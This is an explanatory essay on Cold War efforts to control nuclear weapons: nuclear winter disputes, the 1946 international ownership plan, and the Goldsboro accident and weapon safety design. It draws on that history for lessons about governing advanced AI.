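# Lessons from the Cold War for human control over technologies that can end civilisation

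## What it means to control a nuclear weapon, and what would count as a lesson

Nuclear weapons get their explosive power from the nuclei of atoms. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and used them to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and over the next four decades of the Cold War the two countries became increasingly able to destroy each other. During that time, governments developed ways to keep the weapons under human control, including coded locks, chains of command, hotlines, treaties and inspections. People who worry about other dangerous technologies, especially advanced AI, now study that record for guidance.

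### The weapons and the threat to use them

A nuclear explosion starts with fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 splits, it releases neutrons that split other nuclei, and in a large enough mass the chain reaction grows out of control in about a millionth of a second. Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known together as fissile material. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, so it has to be concentrated in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors and has to be chemically extracted from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that few states have had the means to do either on an industrial scale. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Making even these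 small amounts takes large, expensive plants, which is why so much nuclear control has concentrated on the material.

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off a second stage, in which light nuclei fuse. A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT, a conventional explosive, that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tonnes of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The first full thermonuclear test, in 1952, yielded about 10 megatons, nearly 700 times as much. Typical American and Russian warheads today are thermonuclear and yield between roughly a hundred and several hundred kilotons.

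Most nuclear weapons would travel by missile. A land-based intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. No reliable defence exists against a large missile attack, so the nuclear states have relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by being able to retaliate. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, each superpower tried to build enough destructive capability to make the other afraid to strike first. The strategist Bernard Brodie anticipated this change in 1946, when he wrote that the chief purpose of the armed forces had until then been to win wars, but from then on "must be to avert them".

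Deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike to make retaliation unbearable. States usually protect their weapons by hiding submarines at sea and moving missiles by road or rail, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. A state that doubts its weapons would survive has a reason to launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its leaders then have minutes to decide whether the sensors are right.

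The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025), and most of the reduction since then came in the 1990s. In January 2026 nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, 2026). About 9,745 of those were available for use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total still falls each year, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow*, 2026). These figures are estimates, based partly on how much fissile material each state has probably produced. Estimating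 became harder in February 2026, when the last treaty requiring the United States and Russia to declare their deployed forces expired.

### What "can end civilisation" means

Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has worked on the question since the early 1980s, thinks explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as radioactive fallout would. Famine could raise the toll another tenfold, to nearly the population of the planet, according to the notice for Toon's Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Published estimates range from no deaths to everyone dying, according to the same notice.

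Almost all of that spread comes from disagreement about smoke. Burning cities would produce soot. Rain washes out low-lying soot within days or weeks, but soot that gets above the weather, higher than about 12 kilometres, warms in the sun, rises further and can stay up for years. It blocks sunlight, which cools the land below, reduces rainfall and makes harvests fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. This is called nuclear winter.

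University climate and crop modellers estimate the resulting deaths at more than 2 billion for the larger scenarios of a war between India and Pakistan, and at more than 5 billion for a war between the United States and Russia. The second figure assumes 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, 150 million tonnes of soot and a complete halt to international food trade. By comparison, the largest scenario that the National Academies propose for future modelling has 2,000 warheads.

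Scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan in which a hundred 15-kiloton bombs exploded. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper atmosphere, as earlier studies had done, they got much the same cooling. When they simulated the fires as well, they got 3.7 million tonnes of soot, most of which stayed below the stratosphere, and no nuclear winter. The two camps broadly agree about how soot in the upper atmosphere affects the climate, but disagree about how much soot there would be and what kind of fire would lift it that high. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains the split the same way.

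A study from Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, suggests that the climate effects of a regional nuclear war depend heavily on an unknown, the amount of fuel that burns on each square centimetre of city. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist, Tang and colleagues (2020) simulated different amounts. In the simulations with 1 gram, the soot soon washed out and had no effect on the global climate. With 16 grams, and a hundred fires burning at once like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier models.

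More climate modelling of the old kind will not settle the dispute over whether soot from a nuclear war would reach the stratosphere. In *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, Piacente (2026) reports that Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter found that a nuclear conflict on that border would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 °C in the first year and disturb the climate for about six years. But their simulation begins with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, so it doesn't test whether the soot would get there.

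Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists' views on the climate effects divide by employer. University scientists mostly expect severe effects, and many of them think those effects undermine any plan to strike first. The weapons laboratories mostly expect mild effects and stand to gain from a strong nuclear posture. Ross trusts the universities more but grants that real uncertainties remain, and having a stake in the answer does not make a fire model wrong. The National Academies mostly declined to say which side is right. They ran no models of their own, left fallout out of their review, and warned that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the detonations to the effects on harvests. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 and, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), was still updating the science in November 2026.

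A technology can end civilisation if its worst credible use would kill a large part of humanity and bring down food supply, power, trade and government across most of the world, including in countries that were not involved. If the university modellers are even roughly right about a large war, nuclear weapons meet this definition through famine alone. The case is weaker if the laboratories are right and their result carries over from a hundred small bombs to thousands of large ones, which neither study tests. Hundreds of millions could still die, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from any blast. This evidence supports the claim that nuclear weapons can end civilisation, but not that their use would.

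### Three tasks that go by the name of control

The Modern War Institute essay argues that nuclear security is ultimately a matter of controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties. These measures do not always control the same people, and "control" covers at least three tasks.

Controlling nuclear weapons involves three jobs. The first is limiting who has the technology, which mostly means stopping the spread of fissile material and the plants that make it. The second is preventing accidental or unauthorised use, such as a bomb going off in a plane crash, a thief using a stolen warhead, or an officer firing without orders. The third is preventing disastrous use by those in charge, when everything works as designed and the order is lawful, but the leader who gives it is panicking, misinformed, or convinced during a crisis that the enemy is about to shoot.

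*Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes four pathways to nuclear use: doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental. Locks and discipline deal with unauthorised and accidental use. Doctrinal use, in which a state carries out its stated policy, and escalatory use, in which a conflict grows until someone uses a nuclear weapon, depend on leaders' decisions. A false alarm belongs partly to each group, because a faulty sensor can set it off but only a leader's order can turn it into nuclear use.

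Success at one job is little evidence of success at the others. A coded lock that keeps a sergeant from firing a weapon does not restrain a president, and a treaty that keeps a new country from building a bomb makes no existing bomb safer. The jobs can conflict. If only one person can order a launch, a mutinous general is less of a danger, but nobody can overrule that person.

Engineers call such a person a single point of failure, meaning one part, person or institution whose failure alone is enough to make the whole system fail. Someone who relies on one alarm clock to catch an early flight has a single point of failure. A second clock removes it, unless both clocks plug into the same socket, in which case a power cut stops both. That is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. It is the worse problem, because counting the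 safeguards does not reveal it. A leader with sole authority to launch is a single point of failure in two ways. The leader might give a mad order, or an enemy might kill the leader so that no order ever comes. The obvious remedy for the second danger is to let more people launch, but that brings back the risk of a mutinous general launching without orders.

### When a lesson transfers

McNamara (2024) observes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that policymakers find historical analogies most tempting when they are unsure what to do. Comparing unlike things can then produce flawed or futile policy, so we need some test of whether an analogy holds.

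To draw a lesson from a Cold War safeguard, we have to explain the steps by which it prevented a disaster and the conditions that let those steps work. The fact that the safeguard existed and the disaster never came does not show that one caused the other. The lesson applies to another technology to the extent that the same conditions hold there. For control of fissile material, both the steps and the conditions are fairly clear. No one can build a nuclear weapon without the material, so whoever controls it decides who can build one. This works because the material is physical, radioactive and hard to produce, and because few places produce it. Using the same approach for another technology requires an input that is just as indispensable and just as easy to count. For AI the usual candidate is compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs the models. However,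 a finished model is far easier to copy than a bomb, which limits the comparison.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars use the nuclear record in 43 works. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword, read the titles, abstracts and introductions of the results, and followed reference lists to find more. The review includes works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excludes those that discuss the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, or that make no recommendations for AI.

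The works fall into four problem areas. Some study the years around 1945 to see how societies first cope with a transformative technology. Others cover international security, including arms races and deterrence. A large group examines international institutions and agreements, most often using the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. A newer group examines domestic safety rules, drawing precedents from the regulation of nuclear power plants.

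Hatz's main finding is that much of this work does not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely alike. The nuclear literature supplies concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, that help people say precisely how another rivalry differs. It also supplies warnings about what will not work, and it widens the range of proposals people will take seriously, because statesmen in the 1940s discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body.

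This seems right about the concepts and the bold proposals, which aren't predictions, but the warnings are a harder case. As Hatz says, if a nuclear policy succeeded because of a condition that AI lacks, that difference is itself the lesson. But the failure of a nuclear policy is a reason to avoid a similar policy for AI only if the cause of the failure is present again, and that requires as much similarity as copying a success. The sample is also somewhat biased, because the selection would tend to exclude writers who conclude that there is nothing to learn from the nuclear record and so recommend nothing from it. And Hatz maps the lessons without assessing the historical evidence for each one, so repetition by many authors is not much evidence for a lesson.

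Hatz also reports that authors in the field concede that history offers no direct counterfactual, that the sample is a single nuclear age, and that the surviving record may be biased. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the hotline, for example. These limits most weaken claims about the whole system, such as the claim that deterrence explains eighty years without nuclear war. They are less serious for claims about its parts, because that single history includes tens of thousands of warheads, several arsenals run under different rules, and inspections in many countries. Researchers can sometimes compare places that had a particular lock or kind of inspection with places that did not.

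## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, made the first big attempt to control them, which was also the most radical. It proposed that an international agency should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make fissile material for a bomb. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries continued their weapons programmes. People who write about AI often cite the episode because it is a rare case of a government officially offering to give up its monopoly on a decisive weapon.

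### Secrecy first, then candour

Scientists tried to control the bomb before it existed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and had the British government keep the patent secret. After chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938, he pressed physicists in other countries to stop publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. Several agreed, but in 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published a measurement of the neutrons that fission releases, and governments began to take notice. Katja Grace (2015), in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. As well as urging secrecy, Szilard lobbied the US government in 1939 to start its own bomb programme.

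In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before it was ready and to open talks on international control. His memorandum called for a complete exchange of scientific information and a guarantee of common security, but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt when they met. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

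### Why inspection would not be enough

Detailed planning began only after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, needed something to propose to it. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which brought in five consultants: David Lilienthal, who chaired a large public power agency; Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb; and three company executives. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants started with the idea most people had, a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously that this would fail.

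Inspection is difficult because peaceful and military work overlap. Most steps towards a power reactor are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector who finds a country enriching uranium still has to work out what the country intends to do with it. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant under national control would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual workers as well as instruments and accounts. They thought that capable people would not want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not search effectively for kinds of factory they did not know about. Fear that a rival was cheating would give each government a reason to cheat too.

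The consultants proposed to outlaw activities such as uranium mining by anyone except an international agency, whatever the intention. Any other uranium mine would then be a violation, even without proof that its ore would end up in a weapon.

This still looks like the best idea in the plan, but it only works if the forbidden activity is hard to hide and nobody else has a legitimate need to do it. Uranium came fairly close to meeting the first condition. It was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and the consultants understood that rich deposits formed only in special geological conditions. Early in the report they concede that a country might hide even a vast bomb programme, but later they write that this should be impossible once the new agency was at work. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers, but they had no access to Soviet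 territory, so we cannot infer from this how well the agency's geologists would have done.

### What the Authority would own

To meet the other condition, the consultants had to decide which work governments could keep. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve with small changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of suitable quality, and making that into a weapon. This definition covered uranium mining, enrichment, reactors that make plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives. They considered radioactive tracers for medicine and science safe. They said the same of small research reactors and, with some supervision, large power reactors, as long as their fuel could not easily be used in bombs.

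An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would do the dangerous work. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, a metal that can yield bomb material once a country has some uranium to start with. It would run the mines and refineries, and take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where the United States had made the material for its bombs. It would also sell the electricity its reactors produced as a by-product, lease fuel to governments and license their reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, because an agency that knew less about bombs than a would-be violator could not tell what to look for. Its engineers would do much of the inspecting while visiting licensed reactors to give technical advice. The authority might have to convince an international court before entering a suspicious site where it had no right of access.

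The consultants acknowledged that such an agency could not defend its plants against the countries where they stood. To deter seizure, they proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among nations. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once that it meant to arm, and they would have similar plants on their own territory to take over.

The plan depended on no country getting a head start. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official American version in June, said a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and sooner if it had prepared in secret (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He added that presumably nobody would start a war with only one bomb. Even so, a country that had secretly trained its engineers and built its bomb workshops would be months ahead of those that had kept to the agreement. The plan would also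 have put dangerous plants in countries that had none.

### The trouble with denaturing

The consultants could call power reactors safe only because of denaturing, which meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element. The two isotopes differ in weight but behave the same way chemically, so ordinary chemistry could not separate them. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. The consultants acknowledged that a country with a big enough plant could remove the added isotope, and that better bomb designs might one day make removing it unnecessary. But they reckoned that a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. On that basis, about half of all atomic power could stay in national hands.

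The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946 and had to issue a clarification on 9 April. Twelve Manhattan Project scientists signed the clarification, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had also signed the report. In the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that building and using plants to undo the denaturing would probably take between one and three years, or only some months if a country already had such plants. They wrote that it would be unwise to count on even a year unless one could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed. Baruch told the United Nations in June that the public had overestimated denaturing.

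Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative technical fix and think people at the time could plausibly have seen that it was misguided. The criticism is a little harsh for uranium, because ordinary reactor fuel today is uranium diluted in much this way, and a country has to enrich it further before it can make a bomb. It is fair for plutonium, since the mixtures that power reactors produce can still explode. Without reliable denaturing, large power reactors count as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to own most of the nuclear power industry as well.

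### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

President Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable, and Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority but added automatic punishment for violators, which went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could block the Security Council from punishing a country, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters.

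Baruch also settled the timing, which the consultants had deliberately left to negotiation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before the United States gave up anything.

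Baruch inherited part of the order of steps that critics often blame him for. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which people now remember as the generous plan, had much of the same problem. It had already called control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and it expected the United States to keep its advantage through the transition.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a draft treaty that put disarmament first. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violators under its own laws. After objections to this last provision, he said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. But the Soviet Union could veto those sanctions. The treaty would have disarmed the only nuclear power before there was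 a working way to check other countries, and historians think the Soviet government offered it mostly as propaganda.

The argument then stalled over the veto. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates had privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic" from the start, although most American newspapers liked his speech. The clause mattered less than either side claimed. If a country broke the treaty and began building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule could neither stop them nor force them to. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out at the time that the veto made little practical difference.

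By December the two sides had moved closer on paper. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement left. On 30 December the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and sent it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, though token debate continued into 1948.

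### Why it failed

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is probably enough to explain the failure. He committed himself fully to building one after August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. A memory that old is weak evidence, but documents from Stalin's own files point the same way. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, concludes from them that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. However, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, most of the documents deal with the last three months of 1946, so we can learn little from them about what Stalin might have accepted earlier.

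The American terms would have put off even a less suspicious government. The United States could have withdrawn partway through the plan, after learning where the Soviet uranium was and while still holding all its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up the weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. This seemed like ordinary prudence in Washington, because American troops were going home while the Soviet army was still in Europe. Even explaining the plan carried some risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first talks might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

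Secrecy led Americans to overestimate the lead they were being asked to give up. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to get a bomb. The government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly. A government that expects a twenty-year lead has little reason to bargain it away. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

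Domestic politics also hurt the plan. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies turned many Americans against sharing anything. Scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of their effort that year on the fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced more than enough obstacles to make it fail, and that better policymaking would not have saved it. They can imagine it succeeding only if something major had been different, such as Stalin dying in 1945, the two countries being equal in military power, or their leaders being far more frightened of an arms race. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had reason to worry about this, because several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force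 to keep it from getting nuclear weapons.

Nobody tried Bohr's version. An approach in 1944 would have reached Stalin while the United States and the Soviet Union were allies and before he had seen what the bomb could do, and it would have revealed little that Soviet spies were not already finding out. It might have built some trust, but it is hard to believe that it would have secured access to every Soviet mine and laboratory, which international ownership required. An agreement to exchange basic science and let inspectors visit declared plants seems more achievable. That is closer to what the International Atomic Energy Agency, the plan's weaker successor, later did. But it would have left the dangerous plants in national hands, an arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless.

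### Testing the lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a shocking enough technology that arrives during a political crisis can turn proposals that would normally seem naive into official policy. This happened in 1946, but the support was shallow. Truman and Baruch backed a plan that let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process, and both lost interest once the Soviet Union resisted. In a poll from October 1945, 67% of Americans wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17% favoured international control through the Security Council. The episode is good evidence that frightened governments will propose radical plans, but much weaker evidence that they will make the sacrifices those plans require.

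They find that secrecy gave power to whoever controlled the information and led to bad decisions. Groves's forecast is consistent with this, as is a war plan from January 1946 that called for 196 bombs. The United States had about seven at the end of that year, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were. But openness also had costs. In August 1945 Groves supported the release of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian, and the report helped the Soviet programme. Hiding how to build a bomb can therefore slow a rival down, whereas hiding the size of the stockpile and how long the American lead was likely to last mostly misled Americans.

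Their account presents public opinion as powerful, badly informed and easy to manipulate. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. Public pressure helped push Truman to commit the United States to international control before he had got anything in return, and the spy scandal then pushed him towards more secrecy. They say less about how this pressure worked on only one side. Stalin had no voters to worry about, so a campaign that made an American president more willing to compromise had no such effect on him.

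They also recommend giving technical experts a central role in drafting policy. Oppenheimer's role supports this but also shows its dangers. He taught the other consultants the physics and wrote most of the plan, but he also supplied the idea of denaturing, which turned out to be the plan's weakest part. A larger group of scientists set out the limits of denaturing within two weeks, so the record favours consulting many experts over relying on one. The scientists were also far better than Groves at predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. But they had much less influence over the important decisions, and when Truman handed the plan to Baruch, they were unhappy but had no effective response.

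### Reviving the idea for AI

International ownership has come back as a proposal for AI. *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) discusses an international monopoly as one possible way to govern the technology. Such a monopoly could use the consultants' best idea: if only one body may train the most powerful models, anyone else's attempt to train one is a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose.

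The practical obstacles are larger for AI than they were in 1946, when governments owned the dangerous plants and atomic energy had hardly any commercial value. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop most AI, the knowledge is widespread, and AI is already a major economic technology. Governments would have to take over or shut down parts of a working industry, and they would need a more reliable way to separate dangerous AI from safe AI than denaturing was for atomic energy.

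A more basic objection is that a single authority concentrates power, besides being a single point of failure. The Soviet side saw this at once, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. The consultants worried about concentration too. They wanted the Authority to monopolise only what security required, and a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee it. If the Authority collapsed or was captured, other countries would be able to arm themselves because the plants would be spread among countries.

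That last protection looks weak for AI, because a country that seized a finished model could start using it the same day. After seizing a uranium plant, a country would still have needed about a year to build a bomb, and the others could have used that year to respond.

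## Locks, two-person rules and accident-proof designs

After the 1946 plan failed, both superpowers built thousands of nuclear weapons, which their soldiers had to fly, drive, guard and repair every day. A bomb could now go off because a plane crashed or because someone with access decided to use it. The United States tried to prevent both with better engineering and stricter rules.

### Two bombs at Goldsboro

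On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was on airborne alert, flying with live weapons so that a surprise attack on its base could not destroy it. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons.

A Mark 39 bomb had to go through several steps before it could explode. A crew member pulled a cord from the cockpit to remove a safety pin, which allowed a small generator to power the bomb as it fell away from the aircraft. Pressure switches checked the altitude, a parachute opened, a timer ran and the main batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch sent the firing signal. These steps could cause a nuclear explosion only if the crew had also used a 28-volt signal to turn the bomb's arming switch from "safe" to "armed".

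In one of the bombs, the twisting of the aircraft pulled the pin, and every later step followed as if the crew had dropped the bomb on purpose. It landed nearly intact under its parachute and sent its firing signal. Only the arming switch, still on "safe", stopped it from detonating. The other bomb's parachute never opened, so its main battery never came on. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the crash turned this bomb's arming switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts the switch needed to work. A large part of the second bomb, containing highly enriched uranium, is still in the ground. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* gives its estimated depth as about 180 feet. The Air Force bought the right to stop anyone digging there.

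Parker Jones supervised weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. In 1969, Jones reviewed the accident and wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe, as Vermont Public reported in *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). Jones found that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed and that the design was not safe enough for airborne alert, according to The Independent's *Revealed*.

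Other engineers were less sure how to interpret the same facts. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which one of them remarks that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. The film also mentions about 30 incidents in which the same kind of switch had moved to "armed" by accident. Calculating a probability from these incidents would require knowing how often crews flew with such switches, but the incidents make the more reassuring interpretation hard to accept.

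The main mistake was to treat safeguards as independent when a single event could defeat several of them, which is called a common-cause failure. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, had called the risk of accidental detonation negligible, partly because a bomb had four separate controls. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the aircraft set off a sequence that defeated three of them in one bomb. In the other bomb, it also moved the arming switch.

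### Always and never

A nuclear state wants a weapon that always works when properly ordered and never works otherwise. Wellerstein credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with an elegant statement of this "always/never" problem. It is hard to solve because most safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use also make the weapon less likely to work when ordered. An added pin or switch, for example, can stick.

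Crews kept the fissile core of early bombs apart from the explosives until they needed the weapon. Without its core, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion, even if the plane crashed. In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which had the core built in. They were ready for immediate use, which suited bombers on constant alert, but preventing an accidental nuclear explosion now depended on switches.

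A Sandia study from 1959 called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and accepted that a useful weapon could not be perfectly safe. It warned that an accident might look like the start of a war, and that public anger after one might force the military to reduce its readiness. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, wanted a balance between safety and quick reaction. He proposed scrapping the cords attached to the safety pins, mainly for operational reasons. A programme to remove the cords was already under way when they pulled the pins at Goldsboro.

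A safety device in one type of Navy submarine warhead undermined the "always" requirement, that weapons work whenever they are meant to. A wire in the warhead's core absorbed neutrons and so prevented a chain reaction. A mechanism was supposed to pull the wire out to arm the warhead, but after long storage the wire tended to break. For a time, many of the warheads on American submarines would not have worked.

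### Designing for a crash

A typical fission bomb has a shell of conventional explosive around its core. Detonators must fire all around the shell at nearly the same instant to squeeze the core evenly. A fire or a bullet would more likely set off the explosive at one point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation produces practically no nuclear energy. The American standard allows less than one chance in a million of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

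Accidents have tested one-point safety. When a B-52 crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966, conventional explosives in some of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was that the bomb would fire as designed. It also doesn't settle what happens when weapons stand close together. Scientists at Los Alamos worried in 1960, and again in 1975, that one exploding weapon might set off its neighbours like popcorn, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

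In 1968, after Palomares and another B-52 crash in Greenland, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set numerical limits for new weapons. The chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear explosion had to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million if the weapon was in an accident. For 10,000 weapons that each last 20 years, the first limit allows a total risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, or one in two million a year.

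Sandia's engineers tried to meet these limits by controlling how a weapon fails. They put the parts that can fire the detonators behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Electricity can pass through the barrier only at two switches called strong links. One lets it through after receiving a pattern of pulses showing that a person intends to use the weapon. The other does so when sensors detect signs of the right kind of flight, such as a missile's acceleration. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares a missile warhead's strong links to vault doors, one electrical and the other magnetic.

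The barrier encloses weak links, which are parts the weapon needs but that break easily, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the capacitor should fail in a fire while the strong links are still holding, so the bomb can no longer work by the time electricity can get through the barrier.

The pattern of pulses needs to be one that an accident will not produce. Modern weapons use 24 pulses of two kinds, and a random string would match about once in 17 million tries. Designers can't rely on that figure, because a burning circuit does not produce random strings. The layout of its wires makes some faults much more likely than others.

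The same problem affects the links. If an accident has one chance in a thousand of defeating each strong link, and the two fail independently, it has one chance in a million of defeating both. If 1% of those failures share a cause, the chance rises to about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the limit. According to Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link*, this is why the two sets of links use very different designs. Brewer, a safety engineer at Sandia, also stresses layers with independent causes of failure.

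### Old bombs and a clean record

The better designs did not make the weapons already in service any safer. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found they could not calculate how unsafe some of those weapons might be in a fire or crash. Senior officials reasoned that no bomb had gone off by accident, so they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually.

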